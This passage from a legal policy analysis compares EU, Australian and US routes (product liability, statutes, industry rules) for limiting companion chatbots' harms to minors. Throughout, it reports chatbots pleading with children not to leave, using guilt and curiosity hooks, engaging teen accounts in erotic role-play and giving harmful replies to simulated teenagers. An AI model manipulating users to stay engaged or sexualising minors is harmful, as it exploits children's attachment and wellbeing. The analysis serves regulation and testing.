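The Commission's other proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 17, 2026, would regulate companions directly. Article 14 would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", so a friendly chatbot could remain legal. This is less sweeping than the description given by the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

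The KIDS Act would place the same duties on AI companions and general conversational chatbots, so a company could gain little by calling its product an assistant, though Roeingh warns that the outer limits of both definitions are hard to predict. The duties would apply unless the company had established through age assurance that the user was over 18. This is a much better incentive than the one in California's SB 243, which gives a company fewer duties if it doesn't know a user's age.

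Deciding what creates dependency is difficult. Roeingh places the gray area at the point where regular use becomes reliance, for example when a bot acts upset because a child is leaving. A company would have to predict this before launch, and the answer may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Article 14 sets an open-ended duty, and regulators could make it more useful to engineers by publishing test conversations in which simulated children say goodbye. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover training, even though training can produce the emotional behavior the article is meant to prevent.

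By default, the proposal would bar a chatbot from using what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, unless this was necessary for safety. The Commission worries that memory lets a system collect sensitive details and reinforce harmful patterns. Since memory barely affected attachment in the British trial, the rule is easier to defend as a privacy protection than as a limit on attachment. It would also stop a character from using something a child had confided earlier to keep the child online.

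The safety exception matters because a child who writes about suicide one day may not mention it the next. But a company can use the earlier message only if it has kept it, so the exception gives companies a reason to store the conversations that are most dangerous to leak. A short safety flag, such as "recent suicidal thoughts", would reveal less than the full conversation.

Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption looks like a mistake for companion apps, because a small developer can change the model at any time. A character that accepted goodbyes at launch might resist them after the next update, and nobody would have to check for the change.

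The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce these duties. Like the Digital Fairness Act, the KIDS Act needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Europeans injured by companion AI will soon have a clearer route to compensation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the user's phone or on a company's servers. Manufacturers are strictly liable, as in most American states.

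A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The same rule would apply to a small company whose companion app runs on a model rented from another company. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If a company replaces the model behind its app's characters in January 2027, a family could argue that the new directive applies from then on.

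The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". An anxiety disorder diagnosed by a doctor would qualify, but sadness or wasted time would not. Consumers can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A user might therefore have a claim if a faulty update wiped out years of conversations, although these would be hard to value. ActuIA notes that money lost through an AI agent is not covered.

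A company may still argue that a character's words are not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information from what counts as a product, and in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A reader had followed a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours and had a toxic reaction. As in the American cases, a single harmful remark by a chatbot resembles that column, while a pattern of pressing children to stay when they try to leave looks more like faulty software. No European court appears to have decided this question.

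### A claim under the new directive

Suppose a 15-year-old in Germany starts using a companion app launched in 2027. For eight months its characters plead with her whenever she says goodnight. She sleeps badly, and a psychiatrist diagnoses an anxiety disorder. Treatment costs €8,000.

Her family could first request the conversation logs from the company under the GDPR. If the family used the logs and the diagnosis to show that its claim was plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how characters reply when users say goodbye. If the company refused, the court would presume that its product was defective.

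The family would argue that the app lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the people a product is meant for, which would help the family if the company markets the app to teenagers. If the tests showed that the characters pleaded with users after a third of goodbyes, while a rival app's characters almost never did, the family would have good evidence of a defect.

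The family could avoid much of this argument if the company had broken a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the injury she suffered. The court would then presume a defect, even if the regulator had never enforced the rule. It is uncertain whether courts will treat Article 5 of the AI Act as such a rule, and a breach would be hard to prove. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would be a stronger basis, since its purpose is to protect children from emotional dependency.

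The directive could make the most difference on causation. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of teenagers who use apps with characters that plead with them to stay develop an anxiety disorder within a year, compared with 4% of similar teenagers whose characters accept a goodbye. The pleas would then account for two of every six cases in the first group, so the chance that they caused this girl's disorder would be about 33%. She would lose in an American court, where she would have to show a probability above 50%.

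German courts normally require even stronger proof, since the judge must be practically certain. But if the family has proved a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the directive requires the court to presume that the defect caused the injury. The company would then have to prove that the pleas were not the cause. A 67% chance that something else caused the girl's anxiety would not make a German judge practically certain that the pleas didn't, so she could win. The company's best reply would be that a rise from 4% to 6% does not make anxiety a "typical" result of a plea to stay.

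The directive has a further presumption for cases where a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons. The family would still have to show that the defect or causal link was at least likely, so the presumption would not help if that likelihood was 33%.

| Question | Suit in the United States | Claim under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Disputed, and judges may differ | Software is a product, but replies might count as information |
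| How does the family get the company's records? | Through a broad exchange of evidence, usually after the case survives a motion to dismiss | By court order, once the claim is plausible |
| Who proves the defect? | Usually the family, under its state's test | The family, unless a presumption applies |
| Who proves the cause? | The family, to more than 50% | The family, unless the injury is typical of a proven defect or proof is excessively difficult |
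| Can the company's terms limit its liability? | Sometimes, and they may require arbitration | No |
| What could the family receive? | Compensation, and possibly punitive damages | Compensation, at amounts that are usually lower |

The new rules on evidence mostly bring Europe closer to American practice. The presumptions go beyond it, and a family claiming for a moderate injury with good records may do better in Germany than in Florida. If someone has died, the prospect of a jury and punitive damages still makes an American suit the bigger threat to the company. The girl's €8,000 would not worry a large company unless many families claimed, and a small one might not be able to pay. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to.

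### Late countries and a withdrawn proposal

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Nicolas reports that Germany's new rules start that day. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured user normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a presumption that national law excludes. A family should therefore check its country's statute before relying on any of the rules above.

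The EU also considered making negligence claims easier. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's fault caused its AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone with an injury the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as distress without a diagnosis, must rely on national law and will usually have to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the injury.

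## Judging the industry's own rules

Companion chatbot makers wrote most of the limits their products follow today. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, though no statute required it to, and OpenAI and Meta have changed how their chatbots treat teenagers. Companies sometimes cite such changes to argue that legislation is unnecessary, so lawmakers need a way to tell whether an announced change sets a firm limit.

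### Five questions about a company's limit

Suppose a companion company announces that its characters "respect your time". Anyone judging that promise can ask five questions.

1. Is it specific? An outsider should be able to read a reply and say whether it breaks the rule. "Respect your time" fails this test. "A character will not ask a user under 18 to stay after she has said goodbye" passes.
2. Can the public read it? What matters is the rule that staff apply when they train and review the model, which may differ from the one in a blog post.
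3. Who can change it? If the company can drop the rule overnight without telling anyone, parents cannot rely on it for long.
4. Who tests it, and how? A useful result gives the number of test conversations, the kind of account, the definition of a failure and the failure rate.
5. What happens when it fails? The company might retrain the model, tell the parents or publish the failure. It usually owes nothing in law unless the broken promise counts as deception.

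The first and last questions conflict somewhat. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a company that publishes a precise rule takes on more legal risk, and its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording such as "respect your time".

### Character.AI closes its chat to minors

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the decision to pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". Regulators were also questioning the company. The FTC had ordered it in September to explain its practices, and eSafety had sent its legal notice 13 days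 before the announcement.

The limit is specific because it removes a feature instead of promising better behavior. Its weak point is deciding who is under 18. The next day, Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks. Those checks reached Australia only in early 2026, so the ban there probably depended at first on the age users had typed in. A new owner could also reverse the ban, as the state attorneys general pointed out during the bankruptcy.

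### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

On the day in August 2025 that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company said it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them the next month. On September 16, the day bereaved parents testified to the US Senate, it announced its plan to estimate users' ages. Panzer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the company had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm by the time age prediction began to reach users on January 20, 2026.

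ChatGPT's age-prediction system looks at a user's stated age, how old the account is, when the user is usually active and how use changes over time. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can send a selfie to an outside verification company, according to The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT Update Brings Age Detection Feature; EU Rollout Coming Soon* (2026). Since August 2026, the system has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for wanting age prediction, because it planned to use the system to open an "adult mode" to everyone else. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would then have had access to adult mode as well as losing the safeguards for minors.

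OpenAI does best on publishing its rules. Its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, has had a section on users under 18 since December 2025. That section tells the model to avoid romantic role-play with teenagers and to encourage them to seek support offline. The Model Spec also says the model should support people's ties to others, whatever the user's age. These instructions are specific enough for researchers to turn into test conversations.

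In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that a new model behaved as intended in 97% of its automated tests on emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI decided what counted as a pass, chose the conversations and marked the answers. It deliberately picked difficult conversations, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and switch off memory. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating another account. He did this before ChatGPT had age prediction, which could in principle identify the second account as a teenager's. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) still lists age prediction and parents' ability to monitor use among the weak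 points.

### Meta's guidelines and the pause on AI characters

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. The case is the best argument for asking to see a company's working rules, because the people who trained Meta's chatbots were working from this document and not from the public statements about teenagers' safety that parents could read.

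In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with Meta's AI characters. The Associated Press (2025) reported that parents would not be able to switch off Meta's general assistant. This gap is significant because, in the Australian survey, far more children took personal matters to assistants than to companions.

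Meta went further in January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that the company paused teenagers' access to its existing characters worldwide. The pause was to last "until the updated experience is ready", according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*, and Meta alone decides when that is.

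| Question | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Meta's pause on AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Yes | Partly. Romantic role-play is easy to recognize, emotional reliance is not | Yes, but it leaves out the assistant |
| Can the public read it? | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, but the earlier guidelines came out only through a leak |
| Who can change it? | Whoever owns the platform | OpenAI | Meta |
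| Who tests it, and how? | Outsiders can open test accounts, but only the company can see how many minors pass as adults | OpenAI, on conversations it chose itself, and some outsiders | As for Character.AI |
| What happens when it fails? | A minor keeps chatting, perhaps unnoticed | A teenager gets the adult version. Parents with linked accounts may get an alert in a crisis | A teenager who passes as an adult keeps access |

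### What outside tests have found

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with 25 chatbots and described three emergencies to each: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. The assistants referred the teenager to help in 73% of conversations and the companions in 11%.

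That gap is too large to be chance. But three conversations per chatbot are too few to rate any single one, since a chatbot that answers badly in 30% of conversations would still make no mistakes in all three about a third of the time.

Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI before it closed its chat to minors. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to 50 characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups picked the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so a typical child may not encounter harm at the same rate, but this is still a very poor result for an app that had a stricter version for minors.

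The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT in 2025. It asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. Its researchers were trying to get harmful answers, sometimes by saying they needed the information for a presentation, so the figure measures how well the safeguards resist a determined teenager. In March 2026 the same group and CNN reported that eight of ten leading chatbots typically helped users who posed as teenage boys planning violence.

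Common Sense Media's January 2026 assessment of Grok deals more directly with companionship. Reviewers using teenage test accounts found that the app's Kids Mode did not reliably work and that its companion characters engaged in erotic role-play. The app also sent notifications inviting users back to conversations, including sexual ones. The nonprofit gave a risk rating rather than a failure rate. The rating helps parents choose an app, but regulators can't use it to check whether the next version is better.

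App stores publish ratings too, but these depend heavily on developers' questionnaire answers about their own products. Some of the companion companies that eSafety questioned relied on the store's rating to keep children out. A company could therefore describe its app as mild, receive a low age rating and treat that rating as its safeguard.

Most of these tests came before the limits now in force. The ParentsTogether figures can't show whether Character.AI's ban works, and the 53% for ChatGPT predates the teenage version by a year. Repeating the same prompts from new test accounts would be cheap and would show more about the current rules than another announcement from the companies. Age checks need a separate test, with real teenagers or realistic accounts, because even a perfect rule for minors can't protect a child whom the app mistakes for an adult.

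### What companies do better than legislatures

Companies can act faster than governments. Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chat came 27 days after its announcement, while British ministers had made no rule on chatbots more than seven months after Parliament gave them their powers. A company can also reverse a mistake within hours, which matters when nobody knows how a limit will affect isolated users.

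Companies also have knowledge that a regulator would struggle to get. OpenAI could compare two models on emotional reliance and change the training of the worse one. A legislature can ban retention messages, but it cannot see which training examples produced them.

A company's limit can also apply everywhere at once. Meta's pause covered teenagers in Texas and in countries with no chatbot law, and because it was voluntary, no court could strike it down under the First Amendment.

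### Why voluntary limits are fragile

eSafety argues in iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* that internet companies make money from engagement. In the Harvard experiments, a curiosity hook kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. At that rate, an app that dropped the hook while a rival kept it would lose about 23,000 hours of use for every million goodbyes.

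When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, it similarly said that its protections for teenagers on its social media apps would "only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopted them as well (Meta, 2026). Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, and it is a reason not to rely on each company to limit itself. When Character.AI barred minors, for example, small developers advertised replacements to them.

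A company can also drop its voluntary limits whenever it wants. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health but could now safely relax the restrictions, and that it would allow erotica for verified adults. He may have been right about the risk, but nobody outside the company could check his reasoning or block the change.

All three companies made their changes after lawsuits, official inquiries or a leak, which suggests that outside pressure was a large part of the reason. The companies might have made some of the changes anyway, but a legislature that held back because the industry was already improving could remove one of the reasons for the improvement.

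### How Australia's codes work

Australia tried to draw on the industry's knowledge while making its rules binding. Under this system, called co-regulation, industry bodies draft a code and consult the public. The regulator, eSafety, registers the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" (eSafety, 2026). If a draft is too weak, eSafety can reject it and write a binding standard instead. It did this for two parts of the industry in an earlier round, so companies know they may lose control of the rules if they submit a weak draft.

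eSafety registered three codes on age-restricted material in June 2025 and six more that September, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025). The six cover companion chatbots, among other services, and took effect on March 9, 2026. A companion company must either prevent its chatbot from generating sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or check users' ages. It must also provide crisis and mental health information.

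The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million, but eSafety ties it to ignoring a direction to comply. A company that breaks a code can therefore expect a direction first, and a penalty only if it ignores that direction. eSafety has also said it will act against "systemic" failures, so one bad reply to one child is unlikely to lead to a case.

The codes do better than any of the three companies' rules on the third and fifth questions, because a company cannot rewrite them alone and a regulator can enforce them. Their coverage is weaker, because they deal mainly with types of material, such as pornography and content about self-harm, and a character that begs a child to stay produces no such material. This may be a general weakness of letting an industry write the first draft, since companies have more to lose from a rule on engagement than from a rule on pornography.

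### What has changed since

Besides Character.AI, eSafety had questioned three companies, and each has responded in its own way.

- Chub AI blocked Australian users.
- Chai ended free access to its companions and now requires a subscription.
- Nomi promised further age checks.

eSafety welcomed these changes, though a subscription is a poor age check, because a teenager with a payment card can still get in. It is also unclear how much credit the codes deserve. The companies received legal notices in October 2025, five months before the codes took effect, and Character.AI was already under pressure in the United States. The regulator itself does not want to depend on what companies say. In November 2026, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater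 technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

The codes may not last long. On November 25, 2026, Parliament passed a law that puts a general duty of care on online services, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have repealed the industry codes 12 months after assent. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the codes for companions will have applied for less than two years.

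The new duty could cover conduct that the codes miss. In October the lower house extended it to chatbots that imitate emotional closeness and encourage a child to depend on them instead of on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A character that tells a girl every night that she needs nobody else would fit that description, but a single "before you go, I want to say one more thing" probably would not. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

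The draft law left enforcement to eSafety, but Parliament added a right for people to sue. The lawyers quoted by So discuss this right mainly in relation to social media companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that providers will have to assess their risks in writing every year.

The draft's most useful proposal for outside testers, described in Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), was to let eSafety approve covert research using accounts in false names. Companies' terms usually forbid such accounts. With approval, a researcher could pose as a 14-year-old, talk to a character for a month and count how often it tries to keep her talking when she says goodnight.

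## Combining the routes on one limit

A researcher who counted a character's retention messages could give the results to a regulator, a state attorney general or a family's lawyer, each of whom would have to prove something different. From January 1, 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will make their cases easier to prove in those states, because the laws describe the running example almost exactly. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from responding to a minor's wish to leave with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or from otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington's law has a similar ban, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*.

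### No retention messages to minors

The table omits proposals, such as the EU's KIDS Act, and British powers that ministers have not yet used.

| Route | What must be proved, and by whom | How long it takes | Whom it binds | Sanction | How the limit can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tort claim | The family proves a defect or carelessness, an injury and the link between them | *Garcia* took about 15 months to reach a settlement in principle, without a verdict | The defendant | Damages | Another court can decide differently |
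| New EU product liability rules | The family proves a defect and a diagnosed injury, with help from presumptions | No cases yet | The defendant | Compensation | New rulings or EU legislation |
| Oregon and Washington statutes | An injured user, or in Washington also the attorney general, proves that the company did not take reasonable measures | About a year from bill to law in force, then a lawsuit | Every company that offers a companion in the state | Damages, court orders and, in Washington, penalties | The legislature amends the statute |
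| US consumer protection law | A government lawyer proves deception, or substantial injury that users cannot avoid | Almost three years in the states' case against Meta | The company sued | Orders, refunds and penalties | The court amends its order |
| UK Children's Code | The ICO proves a breach of data protection law | About five years from first concern to fine in Reddit's case | Every covered service | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | The ICO revises the Code, subject to Parliament |
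| EU AI Act and consumer law | A regulator proves significant harm under the AI Act, or undue pressure under consumer law | No known case | Every company serving EU users | Fines and orders | EU legislation, or new guidelines |
| The company's own rule | Nobody has to prove anything | Days or weeks | That company | Usually none | The company rewrites it |

Suppose a character pleads with a 14-year-old girl to stay every time she says goodnight. If she lives in Texas, which has no ban like Oregon's, her parents would need to show an injury to sue. The state could use consumer protection law, as it has against OpenAI in a suit alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

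If she lives in Oregon, the new ban covers the pleas. It applies to any "indication" that a minor wants to end the conversation, so it should also protect a child who writes "mum's calling me". But only someone who has lost money or property or suffered another injury can sue, and the statute doesn't assign enforcement to any public official. If a girl loses only a few minutes a night, there may be nobody who can enforce the ban on her behalf.

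In Washington, the attorney general can sue even if no child has been injured. The state would still have to show that the company knew the user was a minor or had directed the chatbot to minors. The law does not define knowledge, though Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* suggests that it could include cases where a minor mentions their age in a conversation.

Oregon's ban probably doesn't cover the curiosity hook, the most effective tactic in the Harvard experiments, because the hook doesn't arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington is more likely to stop it because its list of manipulative techniques is open-ended, and the House-passed text of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) includes "statements designed to discourage taking breaks".

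Statutes can also pass quickly. Oregon's bill became law eight weeks after it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1546* (2026), and companies then had nine months to prepare. That is faster than the lawsuits in the table, although enforcing the statute could also take years.

For this limit, a statute with a public enforcer is the best route. General consumer protection law comes second, because the same officials would have to persuade a court that a minute's delay is a substantial injury. The Children's Code comes third because it works best against pleas that use a child's stored data. A company's own rule is quick but easy to reverse. Tort comes last because few children will have an injury they can prove. If an American court struck down the bans under the First Amendment, consumer protection law would move to first.

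### The reply to a suicidal user

A different limit, for users of every age, is that a chatbot must not encourage suicide and must direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to help. A death is much easier to recognize as an injury than lost time is, and the messages before the death may show what the chatbot did wrong.

Families do sue over such deaths. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before it added four more on October 14, 2026. Not all of them concern suicide, but in Shavell's terms, the chance of escaping suit is much lower for these deaths than for retention messages.

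| Route | Rank for retention messages | Rank for suicidal users | What must now be proved, and by whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute on companion chatbots | 1 | 1 | An injured person or, in New York and Washington, the attorney general proves that the company lacked the required safeguards | Damages or penalties. A court could also bar a companion with no protocol |
| Tort claim | 5 | 2 | The family proves a defect or carelessness and that it caused the death | Damages, possibly in the millions |
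| Consumer protection law | 2 | 3 | A government lawyer proves that safety claims were false or that the practice was unfair | Orders, refunds and penalties |
| The company's own rule | 4 | 4 | Nobody has to prove anything | Usually none |
| UK Children's Code | 3 | 5 | The ICO proves misuse of a child's data | Fines and orders |

The routes differ little from before in how long they take, whom they bind and how the limit can change. Tort moves from last place to second, and the Children's Code drops to last because it protects only children and the main failure has little to do with data. The EU's AI Act also becomes more useful, because significant harm would be easier to show.

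The statute still comes first because it can require a company to look for suicidal messages before anyone dies. Oregon requires the company to provide a referral that includes a link to the 988 crisis line. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company must intervene further, based on clinical best practice. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

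California has gone further for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a second companion statute, SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors. Most of its new duties begin on July 1, 2027. If a company detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Eichen and Leong say the company can choose between these, although Lecher describes the provision as a duty to alert parents.

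A statute cannot easily specify what a chatbot should say forty minutes into a conversation with a suicidal boy, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more for limits on these conversations than for limits on how a chatbot handles goodbyes.

### Breaking a statute as proof of negligence

A family that sues for negligence can also use a statute as evidence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself if the legislature wanted to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The family still has to prove that the breach caused the injury.

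States give such a breach different weight. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it acted as a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have. In Washington, a breach is usually only evidence for the jury to consider. Even if a retention message clearly breaks state law, a family there could still have to persuade a jury that the company was careless.

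The four San Francisco suits that accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law on aiding suicide all plead negligence per se, and one also alleges manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. These families could not use SB 243, which took effect after they sued. A family suing over a death in 2026 could argue under SB 243 that the company had no suicide protocol, without having to prove intent.

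The doctrine helps less with retention messages. Oregon and Washington require "reasonable measures", so to show a breach, a family would have to show that the company's measures were unreasonable, which is nearly the same as proving negligence. The statute would still establish that the company owed the child a duty, which was seriously disputed in *Garcia*.

In its testimony *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, urged legislators to adopt "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements". Such requirements would make a breach easier to prove but would miss behavior that nobody had thought to test.

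### Obeying the statute as a defense

A company that has obeyed every statute can still lose a negligence or product liability case. Courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care, not a full defense, because statutes usually set a minimum. The evidence helps more if the statute dealt with the behavior that caused the injury. If an app sent a child every break reminder the law required, but its character pleaded with her between reminders, the reminders would be weak evidence that the pleading was acceptable.

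Some states' laws are more favorable to companies. In Florida, a product that meets a mandatory safety standard aimed at the harm in question is presumed not to be defective, though the family can try to rebut that presumption. A product that breaks the standard is presumed defective.

A clause in California's SB 243 makes the law's duties "cumulative" to those under other laws, so a company cannot argue that SB 243 replaced its ordinary duty of care. The Oregon law has a similar clause. Neither clause stops a company from showing the jury its compliance record.

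### Safe harbors

A safe harbor would make compliance a full or partial defense. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that some state proposals offer one to companies that follow recognized risk management practices. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would limit developers' liability if they disclosed how their models work, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill is intended for settings in which a doctor or other professional reads the disclosures and checks the model's output. It makes less sense for companions, because no professional does this when a child uses one.

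One argument for a safe harbor is that it gives developers certainty. A small developer has a strong reason to take a test if it can read the test, pass it and stop worrying about an unpredictable jury. It may also be more willing to write down its product's faults if a plaintiff cannot use the document against it. The trade association NetChoice has a related objection to HB5044, a state bill that would hold chatbot providers liable even if they had "exercised all reasonable care". Such a rule would compensate more victims, but a company could not defend itself in court by showing that it had been careful.

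The main argument against a safe harbor is that it removes the reason to do better than the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues favored a regulation set below the ideal level of care because the threat of lawsuits would make up the difference. If a legislature removes that threat, it has to set the regulation at the ideal level, which requires knowledge it probably lacks.

AI companies disagree about limiting their liability. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* describes the industry's wish to avoid open-ended liability. Anthropic opposed the bill as "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To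 Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat published a draft in October that would instead make it easier to sue AI developers.

Suppose an app passes an official test because it sends retention messages after only 0.5% of 1,000 goodbyes from new accounts, but its own logs show that children who have used it for six months receive one after 20% of their goodbyes. A complete safe harbor would protect this company. A better version would create only a presumption of reasonable care, limited to the behavior tested, and the company would lose it if it knew of a problem the test had missed. This version would also need to require companies to monitor their logs, because otherwise they could reduce their legal risk by not checking them.

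### How evidence moves between lawsuits and rules

A family can obtain internal emails and test results through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. People who draft a code rarely see such material unless the law lets them demand it. Internal messages that New Mexico obtained through discovery in its lawsuit against Meta became public in January 2026, Reuters reported. Meta's safety staff had warned in those messages about giving minors access to AI companions capable of sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

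There is no known case of discovery leading directly to a rule for companion chatbots. The nearest example is Adam's Law, which California named after Adam Raine. His parents' lawsuit brought his conversations with ChatGPT to wide attention, but they had found those conversations on his phone rather than through discovery.

Much of what a lawsuit uncovers also stays secret. The judge in the states' case against Meta called the number of requests the company made to seal documents "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit* reports that Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI became fully public only in October 2026, nine months after the state filed it. A legislature drafting a bill that spring would not have seen the redacted passages.

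Evidence that a company produces to comply with a rule can also be used in a lawsuit. If a required assessment warned that a character pleads with children, and the company launched the character anyway, a family's lawyer would want the jury to read that assessment. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says such information can make cases easier to bring and can also help defendants show that their processes were sound.

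Adam's Law will require risk assessments and independent audits, but not until July 2027, so no family can have used the results yet. The closest documented example is from October, when the states suing OpenAI cited the company's admissions about an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Those admissions were not part of a risk assessment of that kind.

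Families may struggle to get the Californian audits. The attorney general can request a report only "for cause", and the copy he receives is confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have sent him every report and required him to publish an annual summary. A family could still ask for the company's copy in discovery. Knowing this, a company's lawyers may try to keep anything damaging out of the assessment, which would also make it less useful to engineers.

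### Where combinations go wrong

Duties from different laws can conflict. Oregon requires companies to intervene further when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, but its ban on making minors feel guilt or sympathy when they try to leave a conversation has no exception for suicide. "Please stay while you call 988" should be legal, but "Think what this would do to your mother" might not be, although some people would say that to a friend. Smaller differences between laws are easier to handle. For example, Gluck expects some companies to send Washington's hourly notices to all users.

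Complying with one state's law can also affect whether another state's law applies. In California, Adam's Law will require companies to switch off long-term memory for children by default. Oregon's law covers only companions that retain information from earlier conversations, among other conditions. If a company applied California's default everywhere, it could argue that its children's version was no longer a companion under Oregon's law, and that Oregon's ban on retention messages did not apply. A court might reject the argument because the memory feature still exists, but legislators could avoid the dispute by leaving memory out of the definition.

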